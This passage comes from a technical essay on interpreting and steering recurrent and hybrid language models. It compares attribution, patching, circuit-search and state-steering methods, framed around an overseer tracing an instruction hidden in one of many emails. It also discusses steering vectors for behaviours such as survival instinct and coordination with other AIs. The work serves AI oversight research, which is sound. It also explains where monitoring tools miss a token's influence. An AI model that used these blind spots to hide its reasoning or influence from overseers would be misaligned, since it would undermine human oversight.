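MambaLRP scored highest in all the reported text and image tests. In the last row, where gradients flow through A, B and C again, the explanations are much worse, even though this version counts more of the ways in which a token can matter. The drop to 0.144 may partly come from how the rules interact, since plain LRP, which has none of these rules, still scored 2.548. Either way, treating the decays as constants appears to be a good practical choice for a gradient-based method. It does not make the erasing tokens visible, though, and missing them would hardly lower a method's score in a test on ordinary film reviews.

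Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and asked a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba for it. They placed the passkey at eleven depths in texts of three lengths, and the tokens MambaLRP ranked highest accurately indicated its position. They also had a 130-million-parameter Mamba continue texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few tokens of the text, but some were spread throughout it. In one example, the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, and MambaLRP traced this to dates much earlier in the passage.

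LRP no longer needs custom work for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a general version with rules for all 3,421 operations in a 130-million-parameter Mamba. These rules let LRP run from output to input without gaps, but the accuracy of the credit it assigns needs separate testing.

### Testing against known sources

A second kind of test uses tasks where the right source is known. Pitorro and Treviso trained small Mamba models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens. Each copied token should trace back to its original or to a direct neighbour. They measured average precision, which is 1 when a method ranks every correct pair above every incorrect one:

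| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – |
| LATIM, length of each contribution | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LATIM, effect of each contribution on the output's size | 0.47 | 0.71 |

LATIM starts from the same unrolled sum as hidden attention. It follows each token's contribution as a vector through the gate and the layer's output matrix before reducing it to one number. This keeps contributions from different channels from canceling in an average. It makes a large difference in Mamba-2. In Mamba-1, even the best method ranked many wrong pairs above correct ones.

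They also fine-tuned Mamba models to translate and compared the traced links between words with reference alignments. For the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 translating from German, the error rate was 0.84 for hidden attention, 0.50 for MambaLRP and 0.46 for LATIM. The hidden attention and LATIM figures come from whichever layer matched the reference best, while MambaLRP combines all the layers. An overseer has no reference alignments, so could not pick the best layer this way. The whole-model version of LATIM had an error rate of 0.68, worse than MambaLRP's 0.50.

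MambaLRP came first in the deletion test and last in the copying test. The deletion test measures which tokens affect the final output, while the copying test measures whether a method reproduces an expected pattern. That pattern is an assumption about how the model works, since a model could translate a word correctly while relying on context that no reference alignment includes.

When the models made mistakes, LATIM sometimes suggested why. In one example, a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 had to give the number that belonged to one of several keys. It answered 4612365 instead of 5661907, and the traced contributions showed that it had not focused consistently on the right key. Pitorro and Treviso acknowledge that tracing methods are harder to evaluate on tasks like this, where nobody knows which tokens the model actually used.

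### Long texts and hybrid models

Jiang and colleagues at NVIDIA needed a score for deciding which video tokens to discard, and first tried the size of the exact unrolled weight aₜⱼ in the Mamba layers. When they used it to keep about a quarter of the tokens, average accuracy fell by up to 8.1 points. In some layers, the product of the decays had pushed the weights of early tokens close to zero, regardless of their relevance to the question. A score based only on the match between B and C, without the decays, worked much better.

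The exact weight correctly measured how much of an early frame reached one layer's output at one moment. But other layers may retain the frame for longer, or may already have passed its content on to later tokens. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a near-zero weight in some layers that the ninth email had no influence on the answer.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on a transformer, Qwen3-8B, and on a hybrid, Qwen3.5-9B, and compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method that follows importance back through a response in several steps. The figures show the percentage of the annotated evidence that each method found within a fixed share of the text:

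| Task | Share of text | Transformer, FlashTrace | Transformer, DeltaTrace | Hybrid, FlashTrace | Hybrid, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the values of 2 keys | 10% | 46.3 | 67.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 |
| Find the values of 8 keys | 10% | 7.7 | 13.6 | 10.7 | 14.6 |
| Follow a variable through 10 assignments | 30% | 83.4 | 90.5 | 81.9 | 94.2 |
| Combine facts from several passages | 30% | 75.0 | 85.4 | 58.3 | 95.8 |

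The last row gives the percentage of questions for which the method found all the supporting facts. DeltaTrace did better on the hybrid than on the transformer in all eleven tasks with annotated evidence, so recurrent layers do not necessarily make a model's answers harder to trace. It did badly on both models when the question asked about eight keys, considering that a random tenth of the tokens would contain about 10% of the evidence. On the hybrid, DeltaTrace also did better than FlashTrace in deletion tests on most tasks.

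The comparison is limited evidence about the recurrent state, because one in four of the main blocks in Qwen3.5 uses attention. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) had hybrid models process a text, then reset either the KV cache or the recurrent state and kept the other. It concludes that the state does not work as an addressable memory for retrieval. In the tasks where a model has to find a value, most of the credit may therefore have passed through the attention layers, where tracing is easier. A pure recurrent model of similar size would be a better test.

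All of these methods also need the original text. Most of them explain an output, while an overseer may want to explain something found in the state before the model has acted on it. In principle, the backward pass could start from a probe's score or a lens's score for "transfer" instead of the model's response. This would show which tokens led to that score, but the tests above don't measure how well it works.

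### Which difficulties transformers share

Transformers share several of these problems. Beyond the first layer, the entries in a transformer's cache also contain information from other positions. Researchers developed rollout and one of LATIM's scoring rules for transformers because attention weights don't fully show a token's influence. Jiang and colleagues found that rankings of important tokens changed considerably between consecutive early layers in both their transformer and their hybrid model. The transformer's rankings became stable after about a third of its depth, while the hybrid's stayed unstable.

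Jiang and colleagues also measured what share of tokens accounts for 80% of the importance in a layer. The average was 10.9% in the transformer and 30.6% in the hybrid, and within the hybrid it was lower for the attention layers than for the Mamba layers. An overseer tracing a Mamba layer can thus expect a longer list of sources, each with a smaller share. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two models differ in other ways and they computed importance differently for the two kinds of layer.

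Attention has a counterpart to the erasing token, because a new token can reduce the weights of earlier ones. Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each. If a third token arrives and receives a weight of 0.5, the first two drop to 0.25 each. The third token has halved the contribution of the earlier tokens, but the attention pattern shows only its weight of 0.5, not this effect. Liang and colleagues include the effect in their calculation for attention layers, just as they include the gates in Gated DeltaNet.

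The halving has a longer-lasting effect in a recurrent layer than in a transformer with a full cache. In the transformer, it applies to one head at one token. The keys and values of the earlier tokens stay in the cache, the next query produces new weights, and an overseer can look up what the head passed over. When a recurrent layer halves its state, every later token in that layer has only the halved version to work with. To find out what was lost and at which token, the overseer has to rerun the model on the text.

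## Working without attention patterns

A recurrent layer has no attention pattern to inspect, and Mamba-1 has too many hidden attention matrices for them to serve as a substitute. How much this hinders an analyst depends on what people use attention patterns for in transformers and how far those patterns can be trusted.

### How analysts use attention patterns

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the transformer GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is the same kind of problem as the apple sentence in The Gradient. They looked for the circuit, the subset of the model's components and connections that does the task.

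Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. For each of the 144 attention heads, they replaced its direct contribution to the final scores with the contribution it makes when the sentence has three unrelated names instead, and measured how far the model's preference for Mary over John fell. This picked out a few heads in the last layers but didn't show what those heads do. The attention patterns showed that, at the final "to", the heads that supported "Mary" put an average weight of 0.59 on that name, so the researchers guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, they passed names through the heads' value and output matrices, and the same name was among the top five words over 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was under 20%.

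At the second "John", four other heads mattered. Two attended to the first "John", and two attended to the token just after it. The second pattern is typical of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier, an induction head finds B when A appears again. It can do this only if an earlier head has recorded at B's position that A came before it. This pattern therefore led the researchers to look for such a head, and they found it.

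In the same study, some attention patterns would have misled anyone who relied on them alone, and only interventions revealed what the heads did. Two heads attended to "Mary" just as the copying heads did, but lowered that name's score. Another group attended from the final "to" to the second "John", but part of the information they carried was the position of the first "John", which earlier heads had moved to the second.

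### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued about whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a simpler model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their models had one attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, an older recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output.

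Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with a gradient-based measure of word importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change a model's output. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights as different as possible from the model's own that left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative review, the model's weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. Diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. A few words in those notes are strong evidence of diabetes, and moving the weights away from them did change the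 positive predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that nobody had shown a model that would produce these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set them separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models with equal weights on every word, and on two news datasets these did about as well as models with ordinary attention. They dropped those datasets because attention could hardly explain the output on a task that did not need it.

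They then trained complete models to give the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights. This worked on the remaining datasets, although the weights usually could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without changing the predictions. To find out whether the new weights were equally meaningful, they gave them to a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The table shows its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

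| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights must contain real information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much less useful, except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention offers a plausible explanation, but not the only possible one. They accepted that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of how a model reached its output.

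When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network had mixed information between words before the attention layer weighted them, so a large weight on one position could reflect information from elsewhere. An attention layer in a hybrid model also reads positions that recurrent layers have already mixed. The size of the effect may be very different in a modern language model, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a hybrid's attention patterns are as informative as a transformer's.

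Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and reached an intermediate view, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) supports this caution with newer evidence from a language model that sometimes used a word it had been instructed not to use. In cases where the word was otherwise very likely, someone reading the attention patterns could not have told the failures from the successes. Average attention to the word within the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

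Researchers still use attention patterns, mostly to suggest hypotheses that they then test with interventions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation and checks it by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

### Replacing the state

The standard test in transformers is patching, which Ayonrinde used on the apple sentence, and it needs no attention patterns. It takes three runs. In the clean run the model processes the original prompt, and in the corrupted run it processes a version with, say, one name changed so that the right answer changes too. In the third run, the researcher copies a value from one of these runs into the other. A common measure is

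(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the difference between the scores of the original answer and the new one. If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after a patch into the clean run, the measure is (2 + 4)/8 = 0.75. The patch has moved the model a quarter of the way towards the corrupted answer.

In a recurrent model, a researcher can copy one layer's entire state after token t from one prompt's run into another's. The layer continues from the copied state, so the patch can affect every later token. The nearest equivalent in a transformer is replacing all the keys and values that one attention layer has stored up to token t. Because a state patch doesn't separate the effects of earlier tokens, the researcher has to do so by choosing suitable prompts. If the two prompts differ only in one name, their states can differ only because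 of that name.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, showed that patching gives similar results in Mamba and transformers. They used 400 facts, with prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", and replaced Jordan with Pelé in the corrupted run. In Mamba-2.8B, restoring the outputs of the recurrent part had a strong effect only at the last token of the prompt, in the later layers. Attention outputs behave the same way in GPT models. Transformers also have components whose effect is concentrated at the last token of the subject's name, but they found no component in Mamba that specialises in this way.

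Patching has weaknesses in both architectures. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier advice to treat a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution under one particular set-up, not as a full explanation of how the model works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patch can create internal states that never occur in normal use, and that several circuits may produce the same behaviour. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the main copying heads in GPT-2, other heads took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

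### Naming the indirect object in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, applied these methods to a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters, the smallest Mamba that did the task well (about 96% accuracy). They found that prompts with two names were too easy and gave misleading results, so they concentrated on prompts with three. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model has to answer "Lucas". They corrupted each prompt by replacing every occurrence of one name with another, so that the right answer changed.

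Experiments pointed to layer 39. Patching the input to each layer at each token position changed the output most at layers 0 and 39. Removing a layer's output entirely also did the most damage at these two layers, although about half of the model's layers could be removed together with little loss of accuracy.

In the third experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for layers that need to move information between tokens. They fed corrupted values into the convolution of every layer, which also corrupts the state that the convolution feeds. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first they restored. Layer 0 was in only 18% of the final sets of restored layers, so it mostly seems to process each token in place. Layer 15 was in all of them, but its role is still unknown. Layer 39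 is therefore a bottleneck in that the task depends on it, but information about the names also moves between tokens in other layers.

To see what layer 39 stores, the researchers plotted how closely each token's write resembled the layer's state at other positions. The plots had clear lines one token after each name, as if the layer had stored "Lucas" when it reached the next word. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved the names. The convolution multiplies the current token and each recent one by separate weights, so the researchers could patch these parts individually. The part that mattered was the one for the previous token, at the position after the name. Layer 39's convolution had therefore shifted the names forward by one token.

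Ensign and Garriga-Alonso warned against relying too heavily on the plots, because similarity does not establish causation. But the plots suggested a hypothesis to test with patching, as attention patterns had in the GPT-2 study.

They could not say why the shift occurs. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports the same shift in a smaller Mamba and also attributes it to the convolution, so it is probably not specific to one model or task. Because of the shift, someone who looks only at what the layer writes at "Lucas" will miss the name. Newer designs may handle this differently. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post by that model's designers, describes replacing the separate convolution with changes inside the recurrent layer that serve the same function.

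Patching the state showed how the name reaches the answer. Replacing layer 39's state had an effect at every token from the one after the changed name until the last, while replacing the layer's output had an effect only at the last token. Layer 39 therefore stores the name early, carries it through the rest of the sentence and outputs it at the last token, where the model has to answer. GPT-2's copying heads instead retrieve the name by attending back to it from the last token.

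### Swapping one name for another

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether layer 39 represents names linearly, so that adding and subtracting vectors can swap one name for another. For each name and each place in the prompt, they averaged 50 to 100 examples of the vector that enters the recurrent part one token after the name. Then, in a new prompt, they subtracted the average for the name it contained and added the average for a different one. The model scored the new name above the original in more than 95% of cases.

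The first three name positions were interchangeable. For example, an average for "John" computed in the first position also worked in the third. Averages from the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time, were much less compatible with those from the first three. The convolution doesn't reach far enough back to distinguish a first mention from a second, so some earlier layer must have marked the repetition.

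This is good but indirect evidence of linear storage. The researchers changed the input to the recurrent part. That input also sets B, C and the step size, so the swap could change how strongly the layer writes and how much it forgets, as well as which name it stores.

### Searching for the whole circuit

To go beyond layer 39, they adapted two automatic search methods from transformer research. Both treat the model as a graph in which the token embeddings and every layer's output connect to each later layer and to the final output. With 48 layers, this gives 1,225 connections.

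One method, ACDC, patches each connection in a separate run and drops those that make little difference. The other, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects together by multiplying the change each patch would make by the gradient of the score with respect to the receiving layer's input. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that this replaces thousands of forward passes with two, plus one backward pass. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a more accurate variant that averages the gradient over several partial patches.

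They ranked the connections this way and kept the smallest number that gave at least 85% accuracy. They then ran ACDC on the result, with the parts inside each layer now separate, and got a circuit with 88% accuracy on new prompts and a score of 0.84 on the patching measure described above. Accuracy rose because most of the connections ACDC removed had been hurting performance. The search also found the one-token shift in layer 39 again.

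The researchers also modified edge attribution patching to score each connection separately at each token, which gives 24,500 scores for a 20-token prompt. In the resulting graph, almost every layer before layer 39 sends layer 39 information about almost every name, and six other layers seem to form a complicated circuit. When the researchers cut all of layer 39's outgoing connections except those at the last token, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%, so many of the connections that the search retained probably have very little effect.

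### What it cost compared with a transformer

GPT-2's circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name, but this is not directly comparable to 0.84 because the studies used different prompts and different ways of disabling the rest of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) stresses that the circuit found depends on how researchers define the graph, what they intervene on and how they measure success.

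The studies differ more in how much they explained. Wang, Variengien and colleagues sorted 26 heads into seven groups and described what each group does. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso described the role of one layer and listed connections among the others. They did not work out what information moves between tokens before layer 39, or how the later layers turn that layer's output into an answer. They also note that automatic searches don't yet show what the parts they find are for. The GPT-2 account is incomplete too, since it leaves out most of the layers that process each token separately. In its hardest test, disabling certain combinations of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

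Some of the extra work was needed only because the research was early. Researchers had to create MambaLens, a tool for recording and replacing values inside the model, and *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*, by Danielle Ensign and Gonçalo Paulo, explains the architecture to other interpretability researchers before presenting any results. Researchers won't have to repeat this work for the next study of Mamba. The experiments ran on an ordinary workstation graphics card, so computing power was not an obstacle. A more lasting problem is that Mamba-1 has no heads, and there is no obvious way to group the thousands of channels in a layer without them.

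Layer 39 may also explain more than a single layer usually does. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) copied the activations of candidate circuits from one Mamba run into another. Its strongest circuits scored 0.72 for how much the model needed them but only 0.58 for how well they worked alone, and the study concludes that many circuits together produce the model's behaviour. If that is typical, most tasks will not have a single layer that explains so much.

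### What an overseer loses

Losing attention patterns matters least where people used attention weights to explain an output directly. The weights were never reliable evidence for such explanations, so anyone overseeing a transformer already has to confirm them by intervention. Interventions also work on recurrent models, and patching one layer's state thoroughly tests whether that layer's memory matters.

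Cutting a single link between two tokens is harder in a recurrent model than in a transformer. In a transformer, a researcher can set one attention weight to zero and leave the head's other attention weights unchanged. In Mamba, the earlier token's contribution is already part of a state that all later tokens share. Sharma and colleagues list this kind of path-specific test among the methods that don't transfer easily.

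Without attention patterns, an overseer mainly loses a source of clues that is available in every run and requires no second prompt. If an attention head at the word "transfer" puts most of its weight on the ninth email, the overseer has a reason to read that email even if they didn't already suspect it. Patching requires a contrasting prompt, and the overseer can't write one without some idea of what to change. They could replace each of the 30 emails in turn, but this takes 30 more runs and could still miss an instruction split between two messages.

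Hypotheses from transformers can partly make up for the lack of attention patterns. *Towards Universality* found induction circuits in Mamba that are structurally similar to those in transformers, so an analyst who knows the transformer version has a good idea of what to test. However, *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that on a recall task Mamba performs induction through its short convolutions rather than its state. An analyst who assumed that the state performed induction, as attention heads do in transformers, would have patched the wrong component.

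Recurrent models also allow analysis that doesn't depend on attention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work from the 1990s in which Giles and colleagues grouped a recurrent network's internal states into a small number of types and described the network as a finite-state automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Such a description would show how each new word changes what the model remembers. It is unclear whether anything similar is possible for a state with millions of continuous values, which may have too many useful groups to list.

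## Steering and editing a model through its state

Patching a whole state shows whether it affects the model's behavior, but gives little control over what changes. An overseer may want a narrower change, such as making the model more cautious about transfers or removing the ninth email from its memory. A recurrent state seems like a convenient place to make such changes because it carries an edit forward to later tokens without the edit being reapplied.

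### How long an edit lasts

Suppose someone adds a vector δ to a layer's state after token t. The edit then decays like the rest of the state, so n tokens later it survives as

Aₜ₊ₙ … Aₜ₊₁ δ

and can influence the layer's output at every token along the way. At 99% retention per token, a cell holds less than 1% of the edit after 500 tokens. In a delta-rule layer, a later write under an overlapping key can remove the edit much sooner.

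Repeating the edit at every token makes it build up. At the same retention rate, the total approaches 100 times a single edit.

An edit to a transformer's memory can last too. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edited the KV cache once, after the model had processed the prompt and before it began to answer. They added a vector to the key and value at one position in every layer, where all later tokens could attend to it. They argue that this is more stable than adding a vector to the residual stream at every token, because repeated additions compound across layers and tokens while a cached entry stays fixed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the edit raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary steering left it at 74.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the edit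 lowered the same model's score from 68.5% to 67.2%. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes a similar method that changes only the cached values, and reports that editing the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them.

Persistence alone therefore doesn't make a recurrent model easier to steer. Cache edits and state edits also lose their effect in different ways. An edited cache entry never decays, but later tokens may attend to it only weakly, whereas a state edit does decay but until then is part of the array the layer reads at every token.

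### Computing a steering vector

The usual way to find a steering vector is to run the model on two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract the averages. For a recurrent state s, this gives

v = mean(s, with the behaviour) − mean(s, without it)

To steer the model, a researcher adds c × v to the state. The size of c sets the strength, and a negative c reverses the direction. If a cell averages 0.8 in the first set and 0.3 in the second, its entry in v is 0.5, so setting c to 2 adds 1 to the cell.

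This method doesn't require knowing what any cell represents. Averaging cancels features that vary independently of the behaviour, such as the topic. But if the cautious examples are also longer than the careless ones, v will contain some of the difference in length, and steering with it may make the model wordier as well as more cautious.

### The first test of easier steering

Paulo and colleagues hypothesized that a compressed state makes steering easier. They tested this by comparing Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size. Both models were pretrained on the same dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat data. They also compared a larger pair, RWKV-v5 7B and the transformer Llama-2 7B.

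The questions came from a dataset that Rimsky and colleagues had built for steering transformers. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour being tested. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The seven behaviours are coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preference for short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Paulo and colleagues computed each vector at the position of the answer letter. For each multiplier, they reported the result from the layer where steering worked best.

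In the first experiments, steering through the residual stream changed probabilities by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, hardly changed. In the larger pair, some effects were again smaller in RWKV, the recurrent model, than in Llama-2. However, RWKV responded more consistently, since stronger steering did not always produce a stronger effect in Llama-2.

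These results do not clearly support the hypothesis. They don't show that transformers are easier to steer either, since a gap of 0.05 between the best results for two different behaviours is weak evidence. The researchers also left the vectors at their natural lengths because typical activation sizes differ between models, so the same multiplier may not steer each model equally strongly.

They then computed vectors for the recurrent state, which also changed the models' answers. Steering through both the state and the residual stream had a slightly larger effect overall than steering through either alone. But the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two, and for survival instinct in Mamba, adding the state vector slightly weakened the response. They suggest that a residual edit already changes the state, because later layers use the residual stream to compute what they write to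 the state. In the conference version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) claim only "some evidence" that the compressed state can make steering more effective.

In their most striking examples, they asked RWKV-v5 7B for a story about dogs and edited its state once, at the last token before the response. A half-strength vector computed from "Use French" minus "Write in English" produced a story in French about a dog. A vector for hate minus love produced a story about sullen, unwelcoming dogs with scorched fur.

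The examples show that a single edit can redirect a whole response, but they don't show how long the edit itself lasts, because once the first sentence is in French, that text alone makes more French likely. A better test of persistence would be to run the model on the same neutral passage, once after the edit and once without it, and then compare the words it generates next.

### Exchanging one concept for another

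Wang and Reid made more specific edits, using their lens instead of contrasting examples. For any word, the lens gives the direction in a layer's state that most increases that word's score. Let a be the direction for the concept to remove and b the direction for its replacement, both of length one.

Their baseline is coordinate exchange, a method from the earlier work on transformers. It finds how much of a and how much of b the state x contains, and swaps the two amounts:

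x′ = x + V(P − I)V⁺x

Here V is the matrix with a and b as its columns, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which extracts the two amounts, and P swaps them. For directions of length one, the formula reduces to a reflection:

x′ = x − 2 (d·x / d·d) d, where d = b − a

A reflection doesn't always favour the replacement. If the state already contains more of b than of a, the swap reduces b. Wang and Reid therefore proposed sign-guarded steering:

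x′ = x + |a·x| (b − a)

The vertical bars make the multiplier positive or zero, so the edit never pushes the state from b towards a. The table shows both methods on a state with only two numbers, where a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1):

| Original state | After exchange | After sign-guarded steering |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (0, 4) |
| (−3, 1) | (1, −3) | (−6, 4) |

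The second number is the amount of the new concept. Exchange raises it in the first row and lowers it in the other two, while sign-guarded steering raises it in all three. In the first row, sign-guarded steering moves the state one and a half times as far as exchange does, and in the second row it moves the state half as far.

Unlike the ones here, real lens directions are rarely at right angles. In Mamba-2's state, the two directions in a pair are so nearly parallel in 20–38% of cases that ordinary single-precision software would have treated them as one. Wang and Reid used double precision to avoid this.

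### Getting the model to name a concept

In the first set of experiments, the researchers prompted Mamba-1 for a member of some category. In one example, the category was countries, and the model would answer "Canada" without the edit. The edit replaced Canada with Brazil, which started in 20th place among the possible next tokens. An edit succeeded if the new word, which always started outside the top ten, reached the top five. The researchers edited the state, the residual stream or both, at every token of the prompt and across the middle half of the model's depth.

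| Model | Trials | State, exchange | State, guarded | Residual, exchange | Residual, guarded | Both, exchange | Both, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 446 | 31 | 290 | 87 | 417 | 85 | 426 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 335 | 1 | 258 | 120 | 291 | 114 | 333 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 728 | 7 | 662 | 209 | 713 | 207 | 677 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 621 | 0 | 489 | 121 | 605 | 130 | 621 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 399 | – | – | 242 | 298 | – | – |

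Sign-guarded steering did better than exchange in every model and at every site. When both the state and the residual stream were edited, Mamba-2 succeeded in 333 of 335 trials with sign-guarded steering, up from 114 with exchange. The transformer Pythia, which has only a residual stream to edit in this comparison, rose from 242 to 298 successes out of 399. Editing the state alone also brought the new word into the top five in most trials for all four recurrent and hybrid models.

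The direction of the edit matters. Random state edits of the same size as the guarded ones never succeeded in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, and succeeded in at most 17 of Nemotron's 621 trials. In Mamba-2, reversing the guarded edit reduced its successes from 258 to zero.

The size of an edit also affects how well it works. When Wang and Reid capped each edit to Mamba-2's state at a small fixed fraction of the state's size, the new word moved up the ranking in 332 of 335 trials but reached the top five in only 49. So many of the 258 successes probably depended on larger edits.

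An older version of the method, without the vertical bars, helps explain the difference. Given the same state, it makes an edit of exactly the same size as the guarded version, but sometimes in the wrong direction. It never succeeded on Mamba-2's state, probably because its edits partly cancel as the state carries them from token to token, while guarded edits add up. The older version did better on Pythia, though, succeeding 399 out of 399 times, so the guard does not help every model.

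Combining edits can also make the result worse. In the Brazil example, the guarded edit moved "Brazil" to first place when applied to the residual stream and to second when applied to the state. With both edits at once, "Brazil" fell to 11,560th place, and the model's top choice was the fragment "b". Across all the Mamba-3 examples, adding the state edit to the residual edit reduced successes from 713 to 677.

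In another test, Wang and Reid inserted a word's direction into the state at eight times the usual activation size and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They started the answer with a yes, so the model only had to name the word. Nemotron named it correctly in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. When they injected words into the residual stream instead, Mamba-3 named the word in 6 trials and the other three models never did. The test shows that inserted content can reach the output, but it doesn't show that these models notice tampering, because the yes was supplied.

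### Getting the model to use a concept

Replacing a stored name is useful to an overseer mainly if the model then reasons with the new name. Wang and Reid tested this with 90 questions that depend on an unstated concept. One question asks for Einstein's first name without naming him, and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, so the right answer becomes "Isaac". With guarded edits to both places, all four recurrent and hybrid models answered "Newton" instead.

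The table shows the results out of 90. The first three columns come from edits to both places, or to the residual stream alone in Pythia:

| Model | Exchange, requested answer | Guarded, requested answer | Guarded, edited concept itself | Guarded state only, requested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 6 | 4 | 55 | 1 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 7 | 6 | 37 | 2 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 6 | 0 | 74 | 16 |
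| Nemotron 3.5 | 15 | 1 | 73 | 5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 5 | 2 | 72 | – |

Exchange produced the requested answer in only 5 to 15 trials, and when it failed, the model usually began its answer with the same token as before the edit. Guarded steering mostly made the model say the new concept instead of using it, perhaps because the lens finds directions by their effect on the words a model produces. Part of the problem is also that the models were weak at the task. Before any edit, the three Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, and a model that can't answer a question about Einstein may not be able to answer the same one about Newton.

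Mamba-3 is the exception. Guarded edits to its state alone produced the requested answer in 16 trials, though in one of them the model already gave that answer without an edit. Edits to both the state and the residual stream never produced it. In one trial, the edit replaced an elephant with a snake, and the requested answer was "tongue". Editing the state alone produced "tongue", while editing both produced "snake".

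After edits to the residual stream alone, the model also never gave the requested answer and named the new concept in 63 trials, so the residual edit probably overrode whatever the state edit had achieved in the joint edit. Joint edits don't always cancel the effect of the state edit. With the older method and no guard, Mamba-3 gave the requested answer in 12 trials after state edits and 14 after joint edits. Wang and Reid do not claim to know the mechanism.

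With the older method, directions from the readout-only lens succeeded in 19 trials on Mamba-3 and 7 on Mamba-1, compared with 12 and 1 for the full-path lens. The full-path lens gives more weight to lasting content but was worse at changing these answers, so an overseer shouldn't assume that the best lens for reading is also the best for editing.

These counts are not a basis for ranking the architectures. The researchers did not match edit sizes between methods, and edit sizes in the state are not comparable with those in the residual stream. The models also differ in training and ability, and each had its own set of naming trials. The comparison left out edits to Pythia's KV cache, the closest counterpart to state edits.

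### Turning up the activations of one layer

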